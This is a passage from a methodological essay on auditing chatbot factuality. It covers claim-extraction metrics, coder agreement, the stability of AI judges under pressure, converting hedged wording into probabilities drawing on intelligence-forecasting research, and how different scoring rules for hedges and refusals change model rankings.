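FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, split biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Its score is the share of these that a source such as Wikipedia supports. As Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) point out in *TriQua*, a chatbot can inflate that share by making fewer claims. SAFE, a 2024 successor, therefore also sets a target number of supported facts, K. It combines precision, which is the hit rate with supported claims counted as true, with a second quantity, recall:

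Recall = supported claims ÷ K (at most 1)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that FActScore and SAFE treat every claim as verifiable, which makes them unsuitable for most kinds of writing. VeriScore counts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, defines these as claims that describe a single event or state, with all the details of time and place needed to identify it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure and sets K to the median number of supported claims across all the models' responses on a subject.

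The choice of K can decide which chatbot gets the higher F1. Suppose one chatbot makes 10 claims, of which 9 are supported, and another makes 30, of which 24 are supported. The first has higher precision, at 90% against 80%. If K is 9, it also has the higher F1, at 0.95 against 0.89. If K is 18, its F1 falls to 0.64, while the second chatbot's stays at 0.89. When K is a median, adding some long-winded models to the comparison could reverse the order of two chatbots whose answers haven't changed.

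| Method | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | Every atomic fact | Precision |
| SAFE (2024) | Every atomic fact, with context restored | F1 |
| VeriScore (2024) | Verifiable claims, each with its details | F1 |
| Claimify (2025) | Verifiable claims with one clear reading | None, since it only extracts claims |
| TriQua (2026) | Each core fact and each detail separately | Precision |

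The claim counts in Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison differed so widely partly because the methods found claims in different sentences. SAFE found claims in about 93% of the sentences that human annotators thought contained none. VeriScore, which extracted the fewest claims, did so in only 2% of them, but it missed about a third of the sentences that did contain a claim. Claimify found claims in 12% of the sentences without one and missed 6% of the sentences with one. It has the best balance of the three, although one of its creators settled the annotators' disagreements, so the test may favor its definition of a claim.

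A fourth method, DnD, extracted the most claims, but 11% of them did not follow from the answer and its context. An auditor who scored those would be judging the chatbot on claims it did not make.

#### Partial credit for details

TriQua, a later method, is useful to auditors because it scores a claim's details separately from its core. Liu and colleagues use the example of a text saying that France is in Europe and, as of 2026, has 64.5 million people, excluding its overseas departments. VeriScore extracts two claims and gives no credit for the second if any detail is wrong. RefChecker, an older method, splits the text into four subject–relation–object statements, three of which contain the population figure. TriQua also counts four units, but it treats the year and the exclusion as details attached to the population figure.

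The following scores are not from the paper. They come from applying each rule strictly to this text, with one error at a time.

| Method | Units | Only the year is wrong | Only the population figure is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| RefChecker | 4 | 75% | 25% |
| TriQua | 4 | 75% | 75% |

TriQua is fairer when the year is wrong, because most of the sentence is still right, but it is too generous when the population figure is wrong. If the checking model marks only the figure as an error, the date still earns a point, even though a date attached to a false figure isn't a separate success.

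Liu and colleagues tested TriQua, RefChecker and VeriScore on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, running the methods with five models. TriQua's scores were the closest to human scores with every model. In the main test, they differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. These differences are small, and RefChecker often ranked the biographies as well as TriQua or better. The human scores were based on atomic facts, which favors methods that count small units.

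An auditor could adapt TriQua by attaching a hedge to its claim as one more detail. The hedge should not count as a unit, because a chatbot could then earn points just by writing "I think".

### Splitting can change the ranking

Splitting text into smaller claims usually raises the score of a chatbot that packs many facts into a sentence. Suppose one chatbot writes ten sentences with one fact each and gets eight right. Another writes ten sentences with four facts each, of which five sentences are entirely right and five contain one error each. The second chatbot scores 50% if each sentence counts as a claim and 87.5% if each fact does, while the first scores 80% either way.

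| Chatbot | Hit rate per sentence | Hit rate per fact |
|---|---|---|
| One fact per sentence | 80% | 80% |
| Four facts per sentence | 50% | 87.5% |

An auditor who splits text as finely as possible can end up with trivial claims. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" could eventually yield "California exists", which is true but shouldn't earn the writer any credit. Finer splitting also doesn't reliably improve the checking. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the benefits of finer splitting vary with the length of the text and the strength of the model that checks it.

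Written instructions may not determine how detailed the claims are either. When *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* compared methods on a sentence about the mathematician John Nash, all but one produced claims that combined his bachelor's and master's degrees. The paper concludes that the examples in a prompt seem to influence the splitting more than the instructions do. The counting rule should therefore include worked examples, including at least one hedged sentence.

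### Automated scoring of Asimov and Marcus

In 2025, Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* tested whether a language model could take over Arb's job of finding and scoring predictions. The test used one article Isaac Asimov wrote for the *Toronto Star*, in which Arb had found 14 predictions and the model found 15. Another call to a language model matched the two lists and paired 10 of Arb's predictions with at least one of the model's. Arb and the model gave the same score to 7 of those 10.

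The model missed four of Arb's predictions. Two were about fertility, and Spicer thinks the model left them out because he had asked only for predictions related to technology. The other two were about a space station and a return to the Moon, and he thinks the model merged them with other predictions about space. The model's list was still slightly longer, because several of its predictions matched a single one of Arb's. Lists of similar length can therefore be quite different.

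The results also varied from run to run. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted between 6 and 17 predictions from the same article, even with its settings adjusted to reduce randomness. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, varied less, extracting between 12 and 17. Both models are now old, so these ranges don't show how much current models vary, but an auditor should still repeat the extraction and report the range.

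Spicer considers the approach promising for texts with fairly explicit predictions. But he had adjusted the prompt several times to bring its scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement on 7 out of 10 predictions isn't an independent test. The sample is also very small. If it was random, the long-run rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

In 2026, Dave Goldblatt published a much larger automated audit, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. It covered 2,218 "testable" claims from 474 online posts by Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry. Language models extracted and scored the claims, and no human checked the verdicts.

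Goldblatt explained the method in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage. The headline figures came from Claude, which judged each claim as of March 2, 2026, and recorded a verdict without giving reasons or sources. A more conservative process used ChatGPT to group the claims into 164 themes and compare them with AI companies' documents.

"Testable" claims included much more than predictions. One, classed as "descriptive", was that current Level 2 self-driving, in which the human driver must stay alert, is nowhere close to handling real-world complexity. It was marked "supported" and had no time horizon. A critic in the discussion listed other supported claims that hardly anyone would dispute, including "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand". The records quoted there have no separate field for how firmly Marcus made each claim.

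Goldblatt accepted that readers can't audit individual verdicts, and said that using a language model to score claims about language models was a real weakness. He argued that the overall pattern is still informative. For example, Claude marked 57% of 120 claims about AI hallucinations as supported, and 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted. Averaging cancels out random mistakes, but not a consistent tendency to credit obvious statements. Repetition can also distort the pattern, as it did with Senator Graham. The discussion contains no rebuttal from Marcus.

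Luu used almost the opposite rule for Ed Zitron, listing his predictions but not trying to catalog statements that were already false when he made them, such as a December 2024 claim that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber" for over a year. The two critics' hit rates are not comparable, because Luu's rule leaves out some of Zitron's errors and Goldblatt's counts some easy successes for Marcus.

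### Cohen's kappa

An auditor can test whether her counting rule is clear by having two coders apply it separately. The share of sentences on which they agree is a poor measure by itself, because even coders who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label 50 of the same 100 sentences as claims, and their labels agree on 80 of the 100. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose "claim" about 25 times and both choose "not a claim" about 25 times, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

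The same 80% agreement can be worthless if almost every sentence is a claim. If each coder marks 90 of the 100 sentences as claims, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa is −0.11. In that case, the two coders never exclude the same sentence. Chatbot answers to factual questions may well consist mostly of claims, so auditors should publish the full counts along with kappa.

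Metropolitansky and Larson used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works for more than two coders. Their three annotators decided whether each sentence contained a factual claim. Alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.54 in the second. After the annotators discussed their disagreements, it was 0.72 in the main sample, and 0.86 on sentences where both annotators felt confident. Practice probably helped, although each practice round covered only nine answers.

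Coders who agree that a sentence contains a claim may still disagree about how to split the sentence, how firm the claim is, or whether it is true, so each decision needs its own check. Splitting is the hardest to check with kappa, because two coders may list different numbers of claims and someone has to match the lists first. Calculating kappa only on the matched claims, as one might with Spicer's ten predictions, would leave out every claim that only one coder listed.

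A high kappa shows that coders apply a rule consistently, but the rule may still be a bad one. For example, two coders can agree perfectly if they both delete every "I think", even though this removes hedges from the claims.

### How stable are AI judges?

A language model can serve as a second coder, but its verdicts may change even when nothing relevant has changed. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested nine models on 14 judging tasks. In one task, the models judged how much hedging there was in replies to political prompts, giving either a binary verdict or a score on a five-point scale.

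The researchers repeated identical prompts, added random strings of characters, and swapped the order of opposing arguments. Averaged across these tests, each model changed 2% to 9% of its verdicts. The researchers did not paraphrase the prompts, because a small change in wording can change what a rule means. The 2% to 9% therefore doesn't cover rewording, and an auditor who rewords her definition of a hedge would have to test the effect on the judge's verdicts herself.

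Verdicts changed much more often when someone argued with the judge. The table gives the share of hedging verdicts that changed over ten turns of sustained pressure, averaged across the nine models.

| Pressure on the judge | Two-way verdicts changed | Five-point ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 12% | 13% |
| Counterargument | 30% | 11% |
| Appeal to an expert | 39% | 16% |
| Invented consensus against the verdict | 54% | 32% |
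| A mixture of these | 48% | 31% |
| Another model adapting its arguments | 64% | 72% |

The five-point scale looks steadier in most rows, partly because a rating counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points. A shift from 4 to 3 didn't count. The models also differed widely. Averaged over the six kinds of pressure, GPT-5.2 kept 89% of its two-way hedging verdicts, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet kept 13%.

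These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary audit, because the researchers chose borderline items and most AI judges give a single verdict that nobody challenges. The pressure tests matter more if a company can appeal against its score, or if an auditor keeps questioning the judge until its verdict matches hers. The hedging task had no answer key, so nobody can tell whether the changes were improvements. On the tasks with an answer key, between 56% and 63% of the changes under scripted pressure were away from the right answer, and 70% were when the arguments came from another model.

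Disagreement among the nine judges before any pressure was applied was the best predictor of which verdicts would change. An auditor who can run several models can therefore have each one judge every item once, then send the items they disagree on to human coders.

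## Turning hedged words into probabilities

After coders match each hedge to its claim, someone still has to assign a probability to phrases like "probably" or "I think". Researchers who study intelligence reports have faced the same problem for decades, and their results suggest that a speaker's score depends partly on who interprets the hedges.

### What a hedge weakens

In *Hedges*, Lakoff (1973) thought that truth comes in degrees and called it a "convenient fiction" that sentences are simply true or false. He studied phrases such as "sort of" that shift how true a sentence is. "A penguin is sort of a bird" is close to true, but "a robin is sort of a bird" is false because a robin is unquestionably a bird. Hedges like these change what would make a sentence true, without indicating how sure the speaker is.

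Prince, Frader and Bosk studied doctors' conversations in a pediatric intensive-care unit for *On hedging in physician-physician discourse* (1982), and divided hedges into approximators and shields. Approximators, such as "about 40", change the content of a claim. Shields change the speaker's commitment to it, either by expressing doubt ("I think") or by attributing it to someone else ("according to the nurse"). Gribanova and Gaidukova apply the same scheme to interviews and political speeches in *Hedging in different types of discourse*, and say that shields modify an utterance's truth value. Taken literally, this would mislead an auditor, because "I think" doesn't change what she has to check.

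A scorer should turn an approximator, such as "about", into a tolerance and a shield, such as "I think", into a probability. Suppose a chatbot writes, "I think the bridge cost about £200,000," and the real figure was £212,000. If the scorer accepts anything within 10% and reads "I think" as 70%, the claim is true and the squared-error penalty is 0.09. If she instead treats "about" as further doubt, lowers the probability to 60% and accepts only £200,000 exactly, the claim is false and the penalty is 0.36.

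Some hedges are only polite. If a user insists that a bridge opened in 1931, a chatbot may reply, "I think you might have the wrong year. It opened in 1932." The auditor can ask for the date in a new conversation, where the chatbot has no one to contradict. If it then gives 1932 without hedging, the original hedge was probably just politeness. In an audit of reliance, the auditor should still check how readers interpret the polite version, since some will hear doubt.

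A hedge may also apply to only part of a sentence. In "The bridge may have closed because the council ran out of money", it applies to the reason but not the closure. In "Whitlock, who may have trained in Leeds, designed the bridge", it applies only to her training. "The bridge may have opened in 1932 and replaced a ferry" is ambiguous, because "may" could apply to both claims or only to the opening date. If there was no ferry, the penalty is 0.25 when the auditor reads the ferry claim as 50% and 1.00 when she reads it as certain. Coders should flag such sentences so that the auditor can score them both ways.

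A hedge can also come after the claim. One of the five most common hedges in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* was "cannot be excluded", which normally follows the finding it weakens.

### Sherman Kent's odds

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies told policymakers that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent of the CIA what odds he had in mind. Kent answered about 65%, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*.

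Sherman Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give hedged words fixed meanings. They began by assigning a number to each of eleven phrases, but decided that the evidence in intelligence work could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five levels between impossibility and certainty.

| Phrase | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
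| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

Kent accepted "likely" and "we believe" as synonyms for "probable". He treated "may", "might", "could" and "perhaps" as synonyms for "possible", which he reserved for events whose odds nobody could estimate. He also banned adjectives in front of "possibility", which ruled out "serious possibility", the phrase that had caused the confusion.

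It is risky for an auditor to apply Kent's 75% to a chatbot's "I think". Kent hoped readers would take "we think" to mean 75%, but in an official estimate that phrase gives the agreed view of several agencies, and a chatbot's "I think" has no such backing.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted, and one accused him of giving language a bogus precision. The CIA's introduction to Kent's essay says that his efforts to put numbers on such judgments "did not prevail". Kent admitted that many readers would miss a phrase however carefully the writer chose it.

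Surveys confirmed this. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported that people generally agreed on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but disagreed much more about other expressions. In the 1980s the psychologists Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and their colleagues asked people how well different probabilities fitted a given phrase. They found that a phrase covers a range of probabilities, and that the range differs from person to person. In a 1982 study by Ruth Beyth-Marom, readings of "likely" ran from 30% to 80%. If a forecast calls an event "likely" and it happens, the squared error is 0.49 when the word is read as 30% and 0.04 when it is read as 80%. If the event doesn't happen, the errors are 0.09 and 0.64.

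### Having readers supply the numbers

An auditor can ask readers what a phrase means when no dictionary can settle it. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) turned this idea into a four-step procedure in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*.

1. Coders list every event that a document forecasts without an "if". They keep the original wording, even when it is vague.
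2. Several readers go through the document and write down the probability it implies for each event, setting aside their own opinions. They may decline to answer. The researchers average their numbers.
3. Other people, who have seen neither the document nor the numbers, judge whether each event happened. Their five-point scale runs from true to false, with "I don't know" in the middle.
4. The researchers score the averaged probabilities as if the document had stated them.

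One example comes from a 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq, which said outside actors were "not likely" to be a major driver of violence or of the prospects for stability. The coders split this into two forecasts, one about violence and one about stability. Two readers assigned probabilities of 80% and 85% to each, and a third declined. The judges found the forecast about violence wrong and the one about stability right, so the errors (the gap between probability and outcome) were 0.83 and 0.17, an average of 0.50. If the coders had kept the sentence whole, it would have counted as one false forecast with an error of about 0.83.

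The same estimate described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. The three readers gave 70%, 30% and 50% for Turkey succeeding. The phrase contains no hedge, and the readers probably had trouble deciding whether a remark about Turkey's intentions was a forecast. Plain statements were easier but did not get 100% either. "Syria continues to provide safe haven" for Iraqi Baathists got 90%, 95% and 70%. Readers may discount a flat statement about the next two years more than one about a bridge's opening date, but an auditor who enters 100% for every unhedged sentence is making an assumption she could test.

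Lehner and colleagues applied the method to 14 documents: nine from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defense publisher Jane's and two US National Intelligence Estimates. These contained 237 forecast events, of which the judges could resolve 187. Three readers covered every document. On the 201 events for which all three gave a number, their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%, so the choice of reader alone could make the same forecasts appear more or less confident.

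The documents were fairly well calibrated, with an average gap of 11 percentage points between the imputed probabilities and the results. Their average error of 0.36 still seems poor, since answering 50% every time guarantees 0.50. Lehner and colleagues attribute this contrast to analysts leaving out obvious forecasts and mostly mentioning things they expect to happen, so 61% of the imputed probabilities were between 70% and 90%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who only reported events with a 75% chance would have an average error of 0.375 (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75). A chatbot's hedged answers may be just as selective, so its error on them shouldn't be compared with that of a system that answered a fixed list of questions.

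When two judges both gave a definite verdict on what had happened, they agreed 79% of the time. If each is right with probability a, independently of the other, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so a is about 88%. Correcting for the resulting error rate of about 12% hardly changed the calibration results.

Hindsight could also have biased the readers, because they did most of their work years after the events. To check, Lehner and colleagues had readers impute probabilities for three Stratfor forecast documents in March 2011, early in the year the documents covered. The average error was 0.31 for these and 0.38 for comparable older documents, so they found no sign that hindsight had made the older ones look more accurate. Three documents are weak evidence, though, and their errors varied widely (0.10, 0.24 and 0.63). In the worst one, events that happened had a lower average imputed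 probability (32%) than events that didn't (50%).

### Forecasts left without a number

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) uses data that most auditors lack. At a Canadian government intelligence unit, analysts covering the Middle East and Africa attached numbers to their own forecasts in internal drafts, though clients saw only the words. "Almost certain", for example, was assigned 9 out of 10.

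The analysts made 3,881 judgments in about six years, and the number that entered the score shrank at every step.

| Step | Left in |
|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 |
| Forecasts without an "if" | 2,315 |
| With a number attached | 1,943 |
| With a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Without team forecasts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

The scores therefore covered 65% of the unconditional forecasts. The scored forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074, and 94% were on the right side of 50%. If anything, the analysts were too cautious. Their record was far better than that of Tetlock's experts, although Mandel and Barnes point out that analysts answer to skeptical managers and clients, while Tetlock's experts were anonymous.

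The 16% of forecasts without a number used words such as "could" and "might", which the unit considered too imprecise to translate into probabilities. To test their effect, Mandel and Barnes assigned each of these forecasts 50%, which raised the Brier score to 0.097, still a good score. In a separate test, they restored the forecasts with unclear outcomes, using partial outcomes such as 0.25 and 0.75, and got a score of 0.090, which is also good.

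In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), the researchers could translate the wording of only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts (56%) into numbers, a much smaller share than in the earlier study. Those forecasts were again well calibrated and somewhat underconfident. Even with the other 1,609 all set at 50%, the analysts did much better than several guessing strategies.

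A forecast at 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, so scoring a large share of uncodable forecasts at 50% pulls the average toward 0.25. If the 2,013 codable forecasts had averaged 0.074, as in the earlier study, the average for all 3,622 would be about 0.15, which is twice the penalty but still clearly better than guessing.

Leaving out vague forecasts also rewards vagueness. Suppose an analyst makes 60 forecasts at 90% and 40 at 60%, and is perfectly calibrated on both. Her Brier score is 0.15. If she replaces "60%" with "might" and the auditor drops those 40 forecasts, her score improves to 0.09, although she has only made her forecasts less informative. If the auditor instead enters them at 50%, her score is 0.154, slightly worse than if she had kept the original numbers.

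If a report lists ten dangers that "might" occur, meaning about 10% each, the 50% rule treats it as expecting five of them. If one occurs, the average penalty is 0.25 per item, compared with 0.09 had the report stated 10%. Kent would have refused to give such items any odds. An auditor can publish the score both with the vague statements left out and with them counted at 50%, along with the share of statements affected.

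### Reports against a prediction market

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) used imputed probabilities to compare US intelligence reports with a prediction market, where intelligence staff bet points on future events and the price serves as a forecast. The comparison covered 99 questions drawn from 41 reports. Five experienced analysts imputed the probabilities, but most questions had only two or three readers and 16 had just one.

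The market's average error was 0.30 and the reports' was 0.42. The market's questions opened weeks or months after the reports came out, so it had fresher information, but its lead in accuracy was smallest where the delay was longest.

Turning a report into a question sometimes added detail. In an invented example Stastny and Lehner use to show their procedure, the report "cannot rule out" a confrontation between two groups, but the question is about fighting that kills at least 100 people within a week. The reader then has to estimate the probability of a death toll that isn't in the report. The added detail doesn't seem to explain the market's lead, because the lead was slightly larger on the 28 questions that kept the reports' loose wording.

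It is more troubling that the readers' numbers differed by 50 points or more on 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers. Stastny and Lehner suggest that when readings vary that widely, the report didn't make a meaningful forecast.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the study's results mostly reflected its readers' own views. The readers had given their own forecast on each question just before reading the report, and he doubted that anyone could then ignore it. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the probabilities they imputed to the reports. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.194, about the same as the market's 0.188, while the imputed probabilities scored worse, at 0.252. Mandel concluded that accuracy was lost because of the difficulty of extracting a number from a long text.

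Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that a reader's imputed numbers and personal forecasts should correlate even without bias, because they concern the same events. Someone who predicts Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a website's predictions will produce two similar lists, even if the copying is unbiased. So they also compared each reader's imputed numbers with other readers' personal forecasts. The correlation averaged 0.43 with the reader's own forecasts and 0.26 with other readers' forecasts. The difference between the squares of these correlations leaves about 12% of the variance in the imputed numbers for bias to explain.

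That figure is probably too low. If the readers shared an opinion that influenced their readings, the bias would also appear in the correlation across readers, and the subtraction would remove it. But the reply does show that Mandel's 0.52 is too high.

Lehner and Stastny also argued that a hedged phrase may have no correct number behind it. An author who writes "fair chance" may have meant nothing more exact, and Lehner and Stastny were scoring the reports as readers understood them. This is a good answer to Mandel's criticism for an audit of reliance, because readers act on what they understand. The criticism still holds for anyone who wants to know how much the authors knew.

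An auditor of chatbots can avoid much of the difficulty by not asking readers for their own answer first and by hiding the fact in question, so that they rate "I think the engineer was X" without knowing whether Whitlock built the bridge. For a test with new questions, she could adapt Mandel's suggestion for analysts and have the chatbot use a short, fixed list of phrases to which a group of readers has already assigned probabilities.

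### Counting hedge words

Human readers are slow, and a chatbot's log may contain millions of sentences. The easiest automatic method is to search for hedge words. The Hamilton analysts gave each phrase in their dictionary a rating, but many programs only count hedge words.

The number of hedges counted depends on the word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short list that includes "might", "may", "perhaps", "probably", "likely" and "unclear". Under its rule, a match doesn't count if "not" or another negative appears in the three words before it. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which examines models' written reasoning, uses a much longer list that includes "I think", "roughly" and "often". The following counts come from applying the two rules by hand.

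| Sentence | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| "The engineer was probably Ada Whitlock." | 1 | 1 |
| "I think the engineer was Ada Whitlock." | 0 | 1 |
| "The bridge cost roughly £200,000." | 0 | 1 |
| "Whitlock is not likely to have been the engineer." | 0 | 1 |
| "Kellbrook Bridge opened on 4 May 1932." | 1, if the program ignores capitals | 0 |

The short list omits the most common shield in English. The long list includes it but also counts "roughly", an approximator, so a chatbot's rounded figures are mistaken for uncertain ones. The rule about negatives makes sense for "not clearly", but it also discards "not likely", which on Kent's scale still leaves a real chance of the event.

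Better programs avoid some mistakes in classifying hedged phrases. The one in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) labels each phrase as strengthening, weakening or neutral, and doesn't also count "almost certain" as "certain". Its list includes whole expressions such as "Your guess is as good as mine".

People can disagree even about whether a phrase adds certainty or uncertainty. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), three reviewers sorted 536 terms, marking 386 as adding uncertainty, 46 as adding certainty and 104 as neutral, with a kappa of 0.72. They marked "likely" as adding uncertainty, which is right compared with a flat statement but wrong compared with "maybe".

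Counting hedge words also doesn't produce the probability that a Brier score requires. "Probably" and "possibly" each count as one hedge, though they express different levels of confidence, and a sentence with two hedges isn't necessarily half as confident as a sentence with one. Counts can show whether a chatbot hedges more this year than last, provided the list of hedge words stays the same.

### Rating confidence with a panel of models

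Researchers have therefore trained or prompted models to rate the confidence of whole sentences as a person would. Early work checked such ratings against the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* (2019), an internet survey of mostly undergraduates. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues objected that the survey's 18 phrases were too few. They had four chatbots write answers at five levels of confidence, and paid online workers to rate 10,000 of the sentences from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence.

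Tao and colleagues discarded most of those ratings. They kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for the intended level of confidence, and then only sentences with at least three ratings left. That reduced 50,000 ratings to 12,762 and 10,000 sentences to 1,622. The screening removed ratings from careless workers, some of whom had given 100 to outright refusals. It must also have removed ratings from honest readers with unusual interpretations, so the remaining data make people seem to agree more than they do. Only 64 of the remaining sentences were meant to sound highly confident, as many chatbot answers do.

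Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, had three small open-weight models rate each sentence three times, with instructions to ignore whether it was true. They treat the nine scores as a distribution, because readers differ. If the scores have mean m and variance v, the expected Brier score for an outcome y (1 or 0) is

Expected Brier score = (m − y)² + v

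Disagreement among readers therefore adds to the penalty. If a panel rates "I think the engineer was Ada Whitlock" at 70% on average and the claim is true, the penalty is 0.10 when the variance of the ratings is 0.01 and 0.13 when it is 0.04. Lehner and colleagues averaged their readers' ratings before scoring, which leaves out the variance. Stastny and Lehner tried both orders and reached the same conclusions either way.

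The panel's ratings correlated at 0.85 with the human ratings that Tao and colleagues had kept. This is encouraging, but the prompt included sample phrases with their human scores from the same project, and the screening had already removed the hardest disagreements. The nine scores also came from only three models, so they are not independent, and their variance probably understates how much people would differ.

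Word counts and ratings give different results for a sentence such as "I guess the engineer was Ada Whitlock." Neither of the two word lists includes "I guess", so a program that searched only for the listed words would treat the sentence as a flat assertion, although a careful reader would not. When Tao and colleagues screened their workers, they used 99 for "I guess the answer is ..." as their example of a rating far from the experts', and Yeh and colleagues tell their panel to score random guesses toward 0. If Whitlock was not the engineer, the penalty is 1.00 for a flat assertion and 0.16 if the panel settles on 40%.

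The panel's scores can also mislead when a chatbot doesn't answer the question. Suppose it replies, "The surviving records don't show who designed the bridge." Yeh and colleagues prompt the models to score a firm statement that information is lacking toward 100, but Tao and colleagues told their workers to give 0 to any explicit refusal to answer. The reply makes a confident claim about the records without claiming anything about who designed the bridge. An auditor who passes it to the panel unsorted could record near-certainty about a name the chatbot never gave, so she has to separate the non-answers before anyone rates the rest.

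## Accuracy when hedged answers and refusals are counted differently

After sorting a model's replies into plain answers, hedged answers and refusals, an auditor has to decide how to score each kind. Suppose she asks two models the same 100 factual questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 60 (48 right) | 90 (63 right) |
| Hedged answers | 30 (15 right) | 5 (3 right) |
| Refusals | 10 | 5 |

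Four reasonable rules give four different comparisons.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers ÷ all questions | 63% | 66% |
| Right answers ÷ all answers | 70% | 69.5% |
| Right plain answers ÷ all plain answers | 80% | 70% |
| (Right plain answers − wrong plain answers) ÷ all questions | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Dividing correct answers by all questions rewards a model for attempting everything, since a refusal lowers the score as much as an error. This suits an audit of knowledge, or a user who can easily check answers, such as a programmer who runs the code. Dividing by all answers leaves out refusals, which suits someone who can look elsewhere when the model declines, but it counts an answer hedged with "I think" the same as a flat statement.

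Counting only plain answers suits a reader who acts on those and looks up everything else. Model A does best by this rule, although it gives her only 60 answers to act on, against 90 from Model B. Subtracting wrong plain answers from right ones suits a reader who loses about as much from an error as she gains from a right answer. If each error subtracts k points, Model A scores 48 − 12k and Model B scores 63 − 27k. They tie when k is 1, and Model A scores higher than Model B only when k is above 1.

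The models may well have about the same amount of knowledge. Of Model A's 90 plain and hedged answers, 63 are right, the same as Model B's record on its plain answers. But 30 of Model A's 90 answers are hedged, and only half of those are right. Model A is therefore better for a reader who notices hedges, though a reader who ignores them does about equally well with either model.

### SimpleQA and the hedged answer

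OpenAI's SimpleQA was an influential early test with a separate grade for declining. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,326 short questions with one answer each and had a language model grade replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged answer such as "I think the engineer was Ada Whitlock" is graded correct or incorrect, just as it would be without "I think".

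If the correct figure is 120,000, the grading instructions count "100k" as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted, because the vaguer answer neither confirms nor contradicts the correct one. A model can therefore avoid a penalty by adding "around" to a number, but not by adding "I think".

Wei and colleagues combined the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n not attempted:

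F-score = 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n)

"Measuring short-form factuality in large language models" warns that the F-score encourages a model to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure. The threshold is actually lower. The F-score is twice the number of correct answers, divided by the total number of questions plus the number attempted. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator whether it is right or wrong, and a right answer adds 2 to the numerator, so a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 0.40 gains on average from any guess with a better than 20% chance of being right.

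In the 2024 results, GPT-4o attempted nearly every question and got 38.2% of all questions right and 60.8% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, but Claude was right on a larger share of the questions it attempted and would also score higher if each wrong answer cancelled a right one.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the test to 1,000 questions and changed how it grades a list of guesses. A reply offering three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters was graded incorrect under the original instructions. It is now graded not attempted, unless it settles on one pair. This seems right, because someone who offers three incompatible answers hasn't committed to any of them.

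An auditor could easily misread the "Hedged" column in their results. It gives the share of questions not attempted, so it excludes replies that say "I think" and then settle on a name.

Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions, so its rank among the 13 models depends heavily on the scoring rule. It ranked ninth by the share of all questions it answered correctly, seventh by F-score, and second by the share of attempted questions it answered correctly. Scoring each model by right answers minus wrong answers would put it fourth. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier.

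### Subtracting wrong answers

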